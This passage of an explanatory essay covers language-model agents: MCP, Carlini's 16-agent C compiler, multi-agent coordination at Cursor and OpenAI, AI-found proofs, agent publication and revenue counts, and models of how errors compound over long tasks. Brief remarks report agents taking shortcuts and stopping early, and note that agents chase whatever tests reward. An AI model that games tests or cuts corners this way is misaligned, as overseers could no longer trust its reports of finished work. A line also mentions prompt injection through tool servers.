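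Claude Code appeared as a preview on 24 February 2025 and runs in the user's terminal. OpenAI's Codex agent followed on 16 May. It worked in the cloud on a separate copy of the project for each task, using a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on real coding work. By then, according to TechTalks, tool use was part of the training of every leading model. This removed much of the distinction between a chatbot's model and an agent's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a general model. But in September 2026, according to OpenAI, quoted by Willison, it took 17 hours to turn a research-level proof about fluid motion into a form that a computer could check.

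### The Model Context Protocol

A trained agent still needs access to its user's calendar, database or bug tracker. Until late 2024, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each pair of assistant and service, so connecting ten assistants to 50 services would take 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each assistant and each service would need only one implementation, for a total of 60.

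Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, on 25 November 2024. The operator of a service writes a small program, called an MCP server, that supplies a list of tools and their descriptions. The scaffold adds this list to the prompt and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. The model needs no new training to use these tools, but it must be good at using tools it has never seen, a skill developers now train for.

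ChatGPT plugins had worked from similar descriptions in 2023, but only inside ChatGPT. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google soon afterwards, so a company that wrote one server could reach the customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But each connected server's list of tools takes up part of the context window, and each server is another source of text that might contain a prompt injection. Businesses have responded by putting controls between agents and servers. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes registries that record which tools exist and who may use them, and gateways that limit an agent's traffic. The paper relies heavily on vendors' descriptions, so it is better evidence of what companies sell than of how well those products work.

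### Two weeks on a compiler

Methods for working beyond the limit of a context window, such as compaction, notes in files and sub-agents, are easier to judge in a real project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one of the best-documented projects, from early 2026, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no internet access, and the goal was for the compiler to compile the Linux operating system kernel.

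An ordinary Claude Code session eventually stops and waits for user input. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a loop of a few lines that started a new session whenever one ended. The loop ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, which processed 2 billion input tokens and generated 140 million output tokens. The total cost was just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

Each session started in a fresh container with no memory of the others. The agents had instructions to keep a project description and a set of progress files up to date so that the next session could continue the work. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

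Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests. An agent left alone will work on whatever the tests reward, so if the tests are wrong, it solves the wrong problem. The output also had to suit the model's limited context window, so the test program printed a few lines at most and sent the rest to a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both. The model couldn't tell how much time was passing and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

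The result was a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors had to fit in 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for that part. Towards the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, then tried hard to fix the remaining problems but only partly succeeded.

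In a review for his company, Modular, Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, called the code "a competent textbook implementation". He compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, which he thought remarkable in itself. He dismissed the complaint that the model had learned from existing compilers, saying he had learned from GCC too. But the result may not generalise to most commercial projects, because few of them have everything C has: a detailed specification, large public test suites and a finished compiler to compare against. Carlini also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

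In mathematics, results can be checked much more rigorously. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that the company's research system proved the conjecture on the third day of a run, using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns polynomials in *n* variables, each 0 or 1, whose values always stay between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies by a reasonable amount, some single variable must have a substantial influence on it, at least a fixed power of 1/*d*, however large *n* is.

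This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after reading its input *T* times is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining variable until the answer is nearly settled. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

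Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified PSI's result. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, notes that the team had also written the original conjecture in Lean, which matters because a proof checker doesn't check whether it was given the right statement. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford have since written an exposition of the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepted the proof of his own conjecture before understanding it, because Lean had checked it and other experts had understood it. A two-week software project has no comparable guarantee that its result is correct.

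### One agent or many

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published nearly opposite advice within a day of each other. Anthropic described its research product, in which a lead agent plans an investigation and starts several sub-agents that search at the same time. On the company's internal test, this system did 90% better than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent. On a separate benchmark of difficult web searches, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a team may do better partly because it reads and writes more.

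Walden Yan of Cognition argued against multi-agent systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In Yan's example, a user asks for a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent draws a background that looks like Super Mario, another makes a bird that doesn't fit it, and a third has to combine them. Every action involves small decisions about style or structure, and agents that can't see one another's decisions will make conflicting ones. Yan recommended using one agent that works in sequence, with the history summarized when it gets too long.

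The two positions are closer than the title suggests. Searching is easy to split up because agents can read different websites without getting in each other's way, but they can interfere with each other when writing parts of the same program. Anthropic itself said that most coding offered fewer opportunities for parallel work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a controlled study by Kim, Gu and colleagues from December 2025, supports this division. It compared a single agent with four team designs across 180 combinations of design, model and task. Every design had the same tools and token budget, so teams could not do better simply by using more tokens. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every team design did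 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also helped less once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that better models should reduce the need for teams, at least on tasks of a fixed size.

The projects of 2026 were much larger, and the problem was often how to divide the work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor first gave all its agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then kept to small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

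Cursor got better results when it gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without talking to one another, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents working this way wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. Fortune (2026) called the systems buggy, incomplete and expensive to run. The number of lines is also a poor measure of success, since a good browser might need fewer.

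Carlini's 16 agents had no planner and claimed tasks in much the way that had failed at Cursor. Each agent reserved a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and if two chose the same task, the version-control software made the second pick again. This likely worked here because there were fewer agents and hundreds of separate failing tests, so the work was already divided. It stopped working when the agents moved on to Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. A failure then pointed to those files, so each agent had a different bug to work on.

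OpenAI went furthest in September 2026, with a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that the proof covers fluids with a smooth outside force acting on them, one of the versions the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts for its million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system. About 10,000 agents, in groups that tried different approaches, reached the proof in 88 hours. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce the total. Axios reported that OpenAI estimated the cost at "millions of dollars".

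OpenAI's staff did some of the coordinating. After a promising result on a related set of equations, they moved agents from other problems to this one, and used Codex to collect useful findings from each group and add them to other groups' prompts. Dan Roberts, a researcher at the company, told The New York Times that the staff's role was "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". Neither OpenAI nor Cursor reported a comparison with fewer agents and the same number of tokens, so these runs show that very large teams can work, but not that they are the most efficient approach.

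### Whether scaffolds still matter

In 2024, the scaffold clearly affected how well a model performed. The SWE-agent team found that GPT-4 fixed 18% of the bugs in one set with the team's special commands and 11% with an ordinary command line. Two years later, *mini-swe-agent* gives the model only a command line, which suggests that newer models no longer need the special commands.

Carlini's project suggests the same. Carlini had used the compiler as a test for the whole Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. The comparison isn't clean, because Carlini kept adding tests in response to the agents' mistakes. Still, a better scaffold alone seems unlikely to have taken the earliest model that far.

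At Cursor, Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed on task over long runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Lin also found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding. But Lin thought the wording of the prompts mattered more than either the model or the scaffold, and that many improvements came from removing parts. For example, an extra agent for resolving conflicts between workers slowed the work down because the workers could already do this themselves. Lin gives no measurements for these judgments.

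A scaffold's instructions on how to work seem to become unnecessary as models improve, but the parts that give a model information it could not otherwise have are more durable. No model can know whether its change broke a program without running something, and the comparison with GCC was useful because it located bugs that the agents could not separate on their own. Permissions and records, which exist for the benefit of the people in charge, are also more durable.

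PSI credits a research system of its own for the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture but says little about how the system works. Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what it contributed compared with the Anthropic model. He had been surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If OpenAI did try and failed, PSI's scaffold may have made the difference, but so may the Anthropic model, or luck. Running the same model on the conjecture in an ordinary scaffold would help to separate these explanations, but outside researchers can't do this because the model isn't public.

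## Counts of papers, products and money

Agentic AI has grown very fast since 2023 by every available count, but the measured rate varies. Each count depends on how the people counting defined "agent", and some of the growth comes from authors and companies adopting the word.

### Papers

Petrova and colleagues made the comparison that covers the longest period. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for a phrase representing each of three generations of agent research. Because computer science itself was growing, they divided each year's matches by the number of computer science works in the catalogue for that year. They then repeated the analysis with two alternative queries per generation.

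| Generation | Main search phrase | Peak share, per 100,000 computer science works | Range of peaks across all three queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent systems of the 1990s and 2000s | "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 43.6 (2003) | 29 to 44 |
| Semantic Web | "semantic web service" | 142.5 (2008) | 85 to 162 |
| Language-model agents | "agentic AI" | 806.6 (January to May 2026) | 680 to 1,444 |

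FIPA ACL was a standard that gave each message between programs a formal type, such as a request or a statement of fact. Semantic web services were online services with machine-readable descriptions, so that software could find and combine them. "Agentic AI" had already passed both in 2025, at 272.7 per 100,000 computer science works. Its share then roughly tripled in the first five months of 2026, to about one work in 124. That is 5.7 times the Semantic Web's peak share using the main queries, but the ratio ranges from 4 to 17 depending on which alternative queries are compared.

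Petrova and colleagues warn that "agentic AI" came into wide use only in late 2023, so the query misses earlier work under other names. The titles of the ReAct and Toolformer papers, for example, use the words "acting" and "tools". Some of the steep rise therefore comes from researchers changing their vocabulary. That can't explain all of it, because the alternative queries, for "LLM agent" and for "autonomous agent" together with "LLM", also peak in 2026.

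Shares from the 1990s look too high because OpenAlex is missing many conference proceedings from before 2002. Its total for computer science jumps from 154,000 works to 294,000 in a single year. Without a correction, the first generation would seem to peak in 1999.

The heights of the three peaks are also hard to compare because some of the phrases are much broader than others. "Agentic AI" names a whole field, while FIPA ACL was one technical standard that plenty of papers about agents had no reason to mention. Petrova and colleagues note that "intelligent agent" and "multi-agent system" attracted steady interest for more than two decades. So I trust the timing of the curves more than their relative heights.

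A boom in papers is also weak evidence that the technology works. In 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, who had launched the Semantic Web, and his co-authors conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealised", but the number of papers on semantic web services did not peak until 2008.

Staufer and colleagues found more than twice as many papers on Google Scholar mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" from 2025 as from the previous five years combined. That is more than ten times the yearly average for 2020 to 2024. The project's website, AI Agent Index, compares 2025 with "all prior years combined", which is a stronger claim because people have written about AI agents since at least the 1990s. The count includes papers that mention either term only in passing.

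### How "agentic" became the name

Psychologists used "agentic" long before AI researchers did. In his 1974 book on obedience, Stanley Milgram described an "agentic state" in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Albert Bandura later used the word to mean nearly the opposite, people's capacity to direct their own lives. Both senses suit an AI agent, which works on someone's behalf but chooses its own steps.

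Two influential 2023 papers on AI risk had the word "agentic" in their titles: *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. Chan and colleagues treated being agentic as a matter of degree. They considered a system more agentic if it needed less detailed instructions, affected the world more directly, and did more to pursue goals and plan ahead.

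Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Coursera, did much to popularise the word "agentic" among developers. In March 2024 he wrote in his newsletter that "agentic workflows" might drive more progress that year than the next generation of models. His main evidence came from HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises used to test Reflexion. GPT-3.5 solved 48% of them in one pass and GPT-4 solved 67%, but GPT-3.5 solved up to 95% inside an agent loop. The gap depends on how the test is set up, since the Reflexion team had measured GPT-4 alone at 80%.

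That June, Ng explained that he preferred the adjective "agentic" because systems can be agentic to different degrees, whereas people argue about whether a system qualifies as an "agent". The adjective helped researchers stop arguing about definitions, but it also let companies call almost any product agentic.

The first edition of the AI Agent Index, in early 2025, opened with the word "agentic" in quotation marks. By October 2026, the word was ordinary enough to appear in a share prospectus. Anthropic's filing calls its developer platform "our comprehensive agentic development environment", according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

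### Products

That first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), documented 67 systems available at the end of 2024. Fifty of them specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. About half had first become available in the second half of 2024, which suggests rapid growth but probably overstates it, because the team left out earlier agents that were obsolete by the end of the year. The team also left out Auto-GPT, which they classed as a development framework.

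The second edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers only 30 systems.

| | First edition | Second edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of snapshot | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields of information per system | 33 | 45 |
| Systems from US developers | 45 (67%) | 21 (70%) |
| Developer has a public safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Public results from internal safety tests | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
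| Public information on outside safety tests | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The number of systems fell from 67 to 30 because the selection rules changed. Staufer and colleagues wanted to study fewer systems in greater depth, and started from 95 candidates. Besides meeting the thresholds for agency, a product now needed evidence of its importance, which could be at least 10,000 web searches, at least 20,000 stars on GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies. It also had to be open to the public, useful for general tasks, and usable without software engineering skills.

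These rules removed most research projects and specialised tools. The first edition included 18 academic systems, while companies developed every system in the second. Devin, Cursor and SWE-agent were candidates, but none made the final list. Claude Code did, because it can do general work by writing and running code.

New products that met the criteria were appearing at an increasing rate, and 24 of the 30 had launched or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. A commercial directory, AIAgentsList.com, listed more than 600 agents in 2025. Depending on the count used, the field could appear to have shrunk or to have grown rapidly.

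The 30 products also rely on far fewer than 30 independent technologies. OpenAI makes five of them, Google three and Anthropic two. Most of the rest run on models from these three American companies, so a price rise or an outage at one of them could affect many products at once. The main exceptions are the five products from Chinese developers. Another four products come from companies incorporated in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands.

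On the Index's five-level scale of autonomy, chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they do some work and then wait for the user. Browser agents reach levels 4 and 5, and users have little opportunity to step in once the agent has started. Business platforms are at level 1 or 2 while an employee sets up an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. An incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody watching.

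The team based these ratings on documentation and demonstrations rather than experiments. The ratings also depend on settings, so Claude Code ranges from level 1, when it only plans, to level 4, when the user lets it act without approval.

### What developers publish about safety

Staufer and colleagues found that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often relied on tests of the underlying model, which can't show how it behaves once it has tools, memory and permission to act. Developers published capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents.

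The table doesn't necessarily show progress, even though the share of developers with a safety policy or framework rose from 19% to 50%. The second edition selected for large companies, and Casper and colleagues had already found that most of the systems with formal, publicly reported safety tests came from a few large companies. The number of systems with public internal results was five in both editions, so the percentage rose because the second list was shorter.

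The Index measures disclosure, so a blank field does not mean that a developer did no testing. Both teams relied on public information and asked developers to correct it. In the first edition 36% of developers replied, and in the second 23% did, with only four of the 30 entries receiving substantive comments. Disclosure is still useful to a customer who has to choose a product without access to internal tests.

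### Money

Company filings are better evidence than most figures about the AI industry, because a company is legally liable for false statements in them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025.

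Citing Bloomberg, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. This implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so quarterly growth slowed from nearly 150% to 45%.

The filing also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which is a poor measure of what it costs to run agents. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had risen in value. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

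All these figures are for the whole company, including ordinary chat. The best public figures for agents alone are for Claude Code. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts its annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the same figure for February. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, so it can be much higher than actual revenue when sales are rising quickly.

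SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's total run rate passed $47 billion in May, more than triple its February level. The February total was therefore below about $16 billion, and Claude Code made up at least 16% of it. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) still used the $2.5 billion figure for Claude Code, although Anthropic had grown several-fold since the start of the year.

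Even an up-to-date revenue figure for Claude Code would leave out a lot of what Anthropic earns from agents. Other companies build agents on Anthropic's models and pay for each token, which doesn't count as Claude Code revenue. Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work released as a preview in January 2026. In September it began merging Cowork with its chat application, so that a user can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. This will make it harder to tell which revenue comes from agents.

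So far, most of the money seems to come from coding. Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average.

Adding up revenue across companies can overstate the total, because it can count the same money more than once. If a customer pays Cursor for an agent that runs on Claude, Cursor records a sale, and Anthropic records another when Cursor pays for the model. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

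Investment figures are larger still and even harder to attribute to agents. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) describes a $65 billion funding round in May that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The second AI Agent Index had listed the company at $183 billion. By October, press reports put the target valuation for the share sale at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

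Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about 24 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Investors are paying for the business they expect Anthropic to become, which includes much more than its present agents.

Acquisitions show more specifically what buyers will pay for agents. In March 2025 ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, agreed to buy the agent company Moveworks for $2.85 billion. But some of the largest deals don't count as acquisitions. In July 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, and hire its leaders, including its founders. Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company a few days later. A list of acquisitions would include Cognition's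 purchase but omit Google's deal.

### Agent washing

Some of the products in these counts are older software with a new name. In June 2025 the consultancy Gartner used the term "agent washing" for vendors' rebranding of chatbots, assistants and robotic process automation, which follows a fixed script to click through forms and copy data between programs. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did. Its announcement didn't explain how it had tested them, so the estimate suggests that relabelling is common but is less reliable as a measure of how common.

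Renaming products can inflate the reported size of a market without anyone spending more. Suppose businesses spend $10 billion a year on older automation software and $1 billion on agents. If vendors rename a fifth of the older software as agents, the reported market for agents triples to $3 billion. Surveys of adoption have the same weakness, since respondents tend to use the vendor's name for a product.

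While compiling the first Index, Casper and colleagues found many customer-service products sold as "agentic" that didn't meet their criteria. They rejected others, including IBM's watsonx, for not being meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT with GPT-4o. When Staufer and colleagues used AI models to search for candidates a year later, they specified in their prompts that the products "should be actually agentic, not just AI chatbots".

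A misleading label may become accurate a year later. IBM's watsonx Orchestrate is among the 30 products in the second edition. Vendors whose platforms mix fixed workflows with agentic steps don't normally separate the two in their sales figures, so working out how much of the revenue comes from agents would require knowing how customers had set up the software.

These counts leave out some of the most capable agents. The system behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was not for sale, so it would not qualify for the AI Agent Index and had no revenue to report.

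## Theory: how errors add up over a long task

Simple probability suggests that agents should be bad at long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before it, and one failure ruins the task. The agent then finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.99, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of completing 100 steps, it needs a *p* of about 0.993, the hundredth root of 0.5.

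### "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed"

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in March 2023, on a slide for a debate at New York University. It concerns autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, each depending on those before it. If every token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can make *e* smaller but thought that only a non-autoregressive model could solve the problem.

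The formula requires errors to be independent. This condition appears on LeCun's slides, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself as it goes. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) considers this a reasonable rebuttal in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

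For agents, the token version is much too pessimistic. Carlini's team of agents wrote 140 million tokens while building their compiler. If any bad token had ruined the project, a 50% chance of success would have required an error rate of about one in 200 million. The agents made plenty of mistakes, and the tests exposed many of them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but argues that it may not describe the systems people run, in which a verifier checks the work and the model can recover.

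### Adding repair

If the agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors, each step leaves an unfixed error with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so the task succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ. With *p* still at 0.99, the results are as follows:

| Share of errors fixed | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
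| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing 90% of errors makes an unreliable agent fairly dependable over 100 steps. But its success rate still declines exponentially with task length, so it can work only ten times as long as before at the same success rate.

The rate of errors that nobody notices or can undo therefore limits long tasks. An agent with a perfect test for every step could have a low *p* and still finish, because it could retry each step until it passed. This would take *n*/*p* attempts on average, so the number of attempts would grow only in proportion to the task's length. An agent that has misunderstood the request can't rely on this, because the tests it writes may share the misunderstanding.

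Some evidence suggests that agents got better at repair early on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For the same paper, its researchers read transcripts of failed runs. They found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. The newer models still struggled in environments without clear feedback, as one would expect from the argument about repair.

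### Experiments on long execution

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the compounding argument around. If errors are independent and permanent, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s* is

*H*ₛ = ln *s* / ln *p*.

Models can improve rapidly at long tasks even while their scores on short benchmarks rise slowly. A model with a success rate of *p* = 0.99 per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and at *p* = 0.999 the figure is 693 steps. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points would be barely noticeable on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

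They then tested whether *p* stays constant, using a task so simple that errors could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first.

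All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models lasted longer. But even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed constant, it would have been about 95.5% per turn or lower. Since the model started out nearly perfect, its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length. But the more errors the team inserted, the more new errors the models made, and using a larger model did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A plausible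 cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the same pattern, so a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Self-conditioning can't explain why agents fail to complete a flawless run, because the run stops being flawless at the first mistake, before self-conditioning can have any effect. It matters more for agents that could recover, because they have to notice and repair a mistake just when they are more likely than usual to make another. The constant repair rate in the table above is therefore too optimistic for models that self-condition.

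Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The team suggests two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or removing their earlier reasoning from the prompt may have helped. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

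Reasoning models could also add far more numbers in one go. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate per step is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is very different from fixing software. The scoring also gave no credit for correcting a mistake.

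### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps that anyone can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by measuring length in the minutes a skilled person would need. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

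*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the compounding argument with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life is the same thing as METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent's fitted success rate is one half. To find the horizon for any other success rate *q*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *q* and solve for *t*:

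*t* = *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5.

For *q* = 0.8, this gives 0.32*h*, compared with 0.15*h* for *q* = 0.9, about *h*/69 for *q* = 0.99, and about *h*/693 for *q* = 0.999. Each extra nine of reliability then divides the horizon by ten. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes. If horizons keep doubling, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, assuming that horizons doubled every seven months. Faster doubling would shorten it.

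The model was attractive because it had a single parameter and fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. It fitted human performance less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's essay gives the model's prediction at 12 hours as 6.25%, but squaring the success rate each time the task length doubles gives 0.4%, so the model underestimates the human testers by even more than Ord thought.

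### Measured horizons

The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which is its easiest prediction to test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the gap is wider. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives figures corrected for an earlier curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent 50% horizons. It also estimates the effect of noise in the task lengths, since one person's time on a task can easily be three times too long or too short.

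| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's corrected curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Same curve, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| One slope for all models, adjusted for noise | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |
| Half-life model, from the corrected 50% horizon | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 0.32 |

The lowest ratio probably exaggerates the mismatch. METR's curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which flatten it and so lower the 80% horizon while raising the 50% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. METR (2026) had already warned that the two horizons are not independent measurements, because a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately.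 The 50% horizon is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Even so, the adjusted ratios stay well below 0.32. METR's 2025 paper also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones across models, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. So the half-life model seems to consistently underestimate how often agents fail on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and overestimate how often they fail on longer ones.

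### Why success falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the greatest danger is misunderstanding the task at the start. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*].

Here *λ* sets the time scale and *κ* determines whether the failure rate changes. If *κ* is 1, the rate is constant, as in the half-life model. If *κ* is less than 1, the rate falls over time. Hamilton found *κ* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate.

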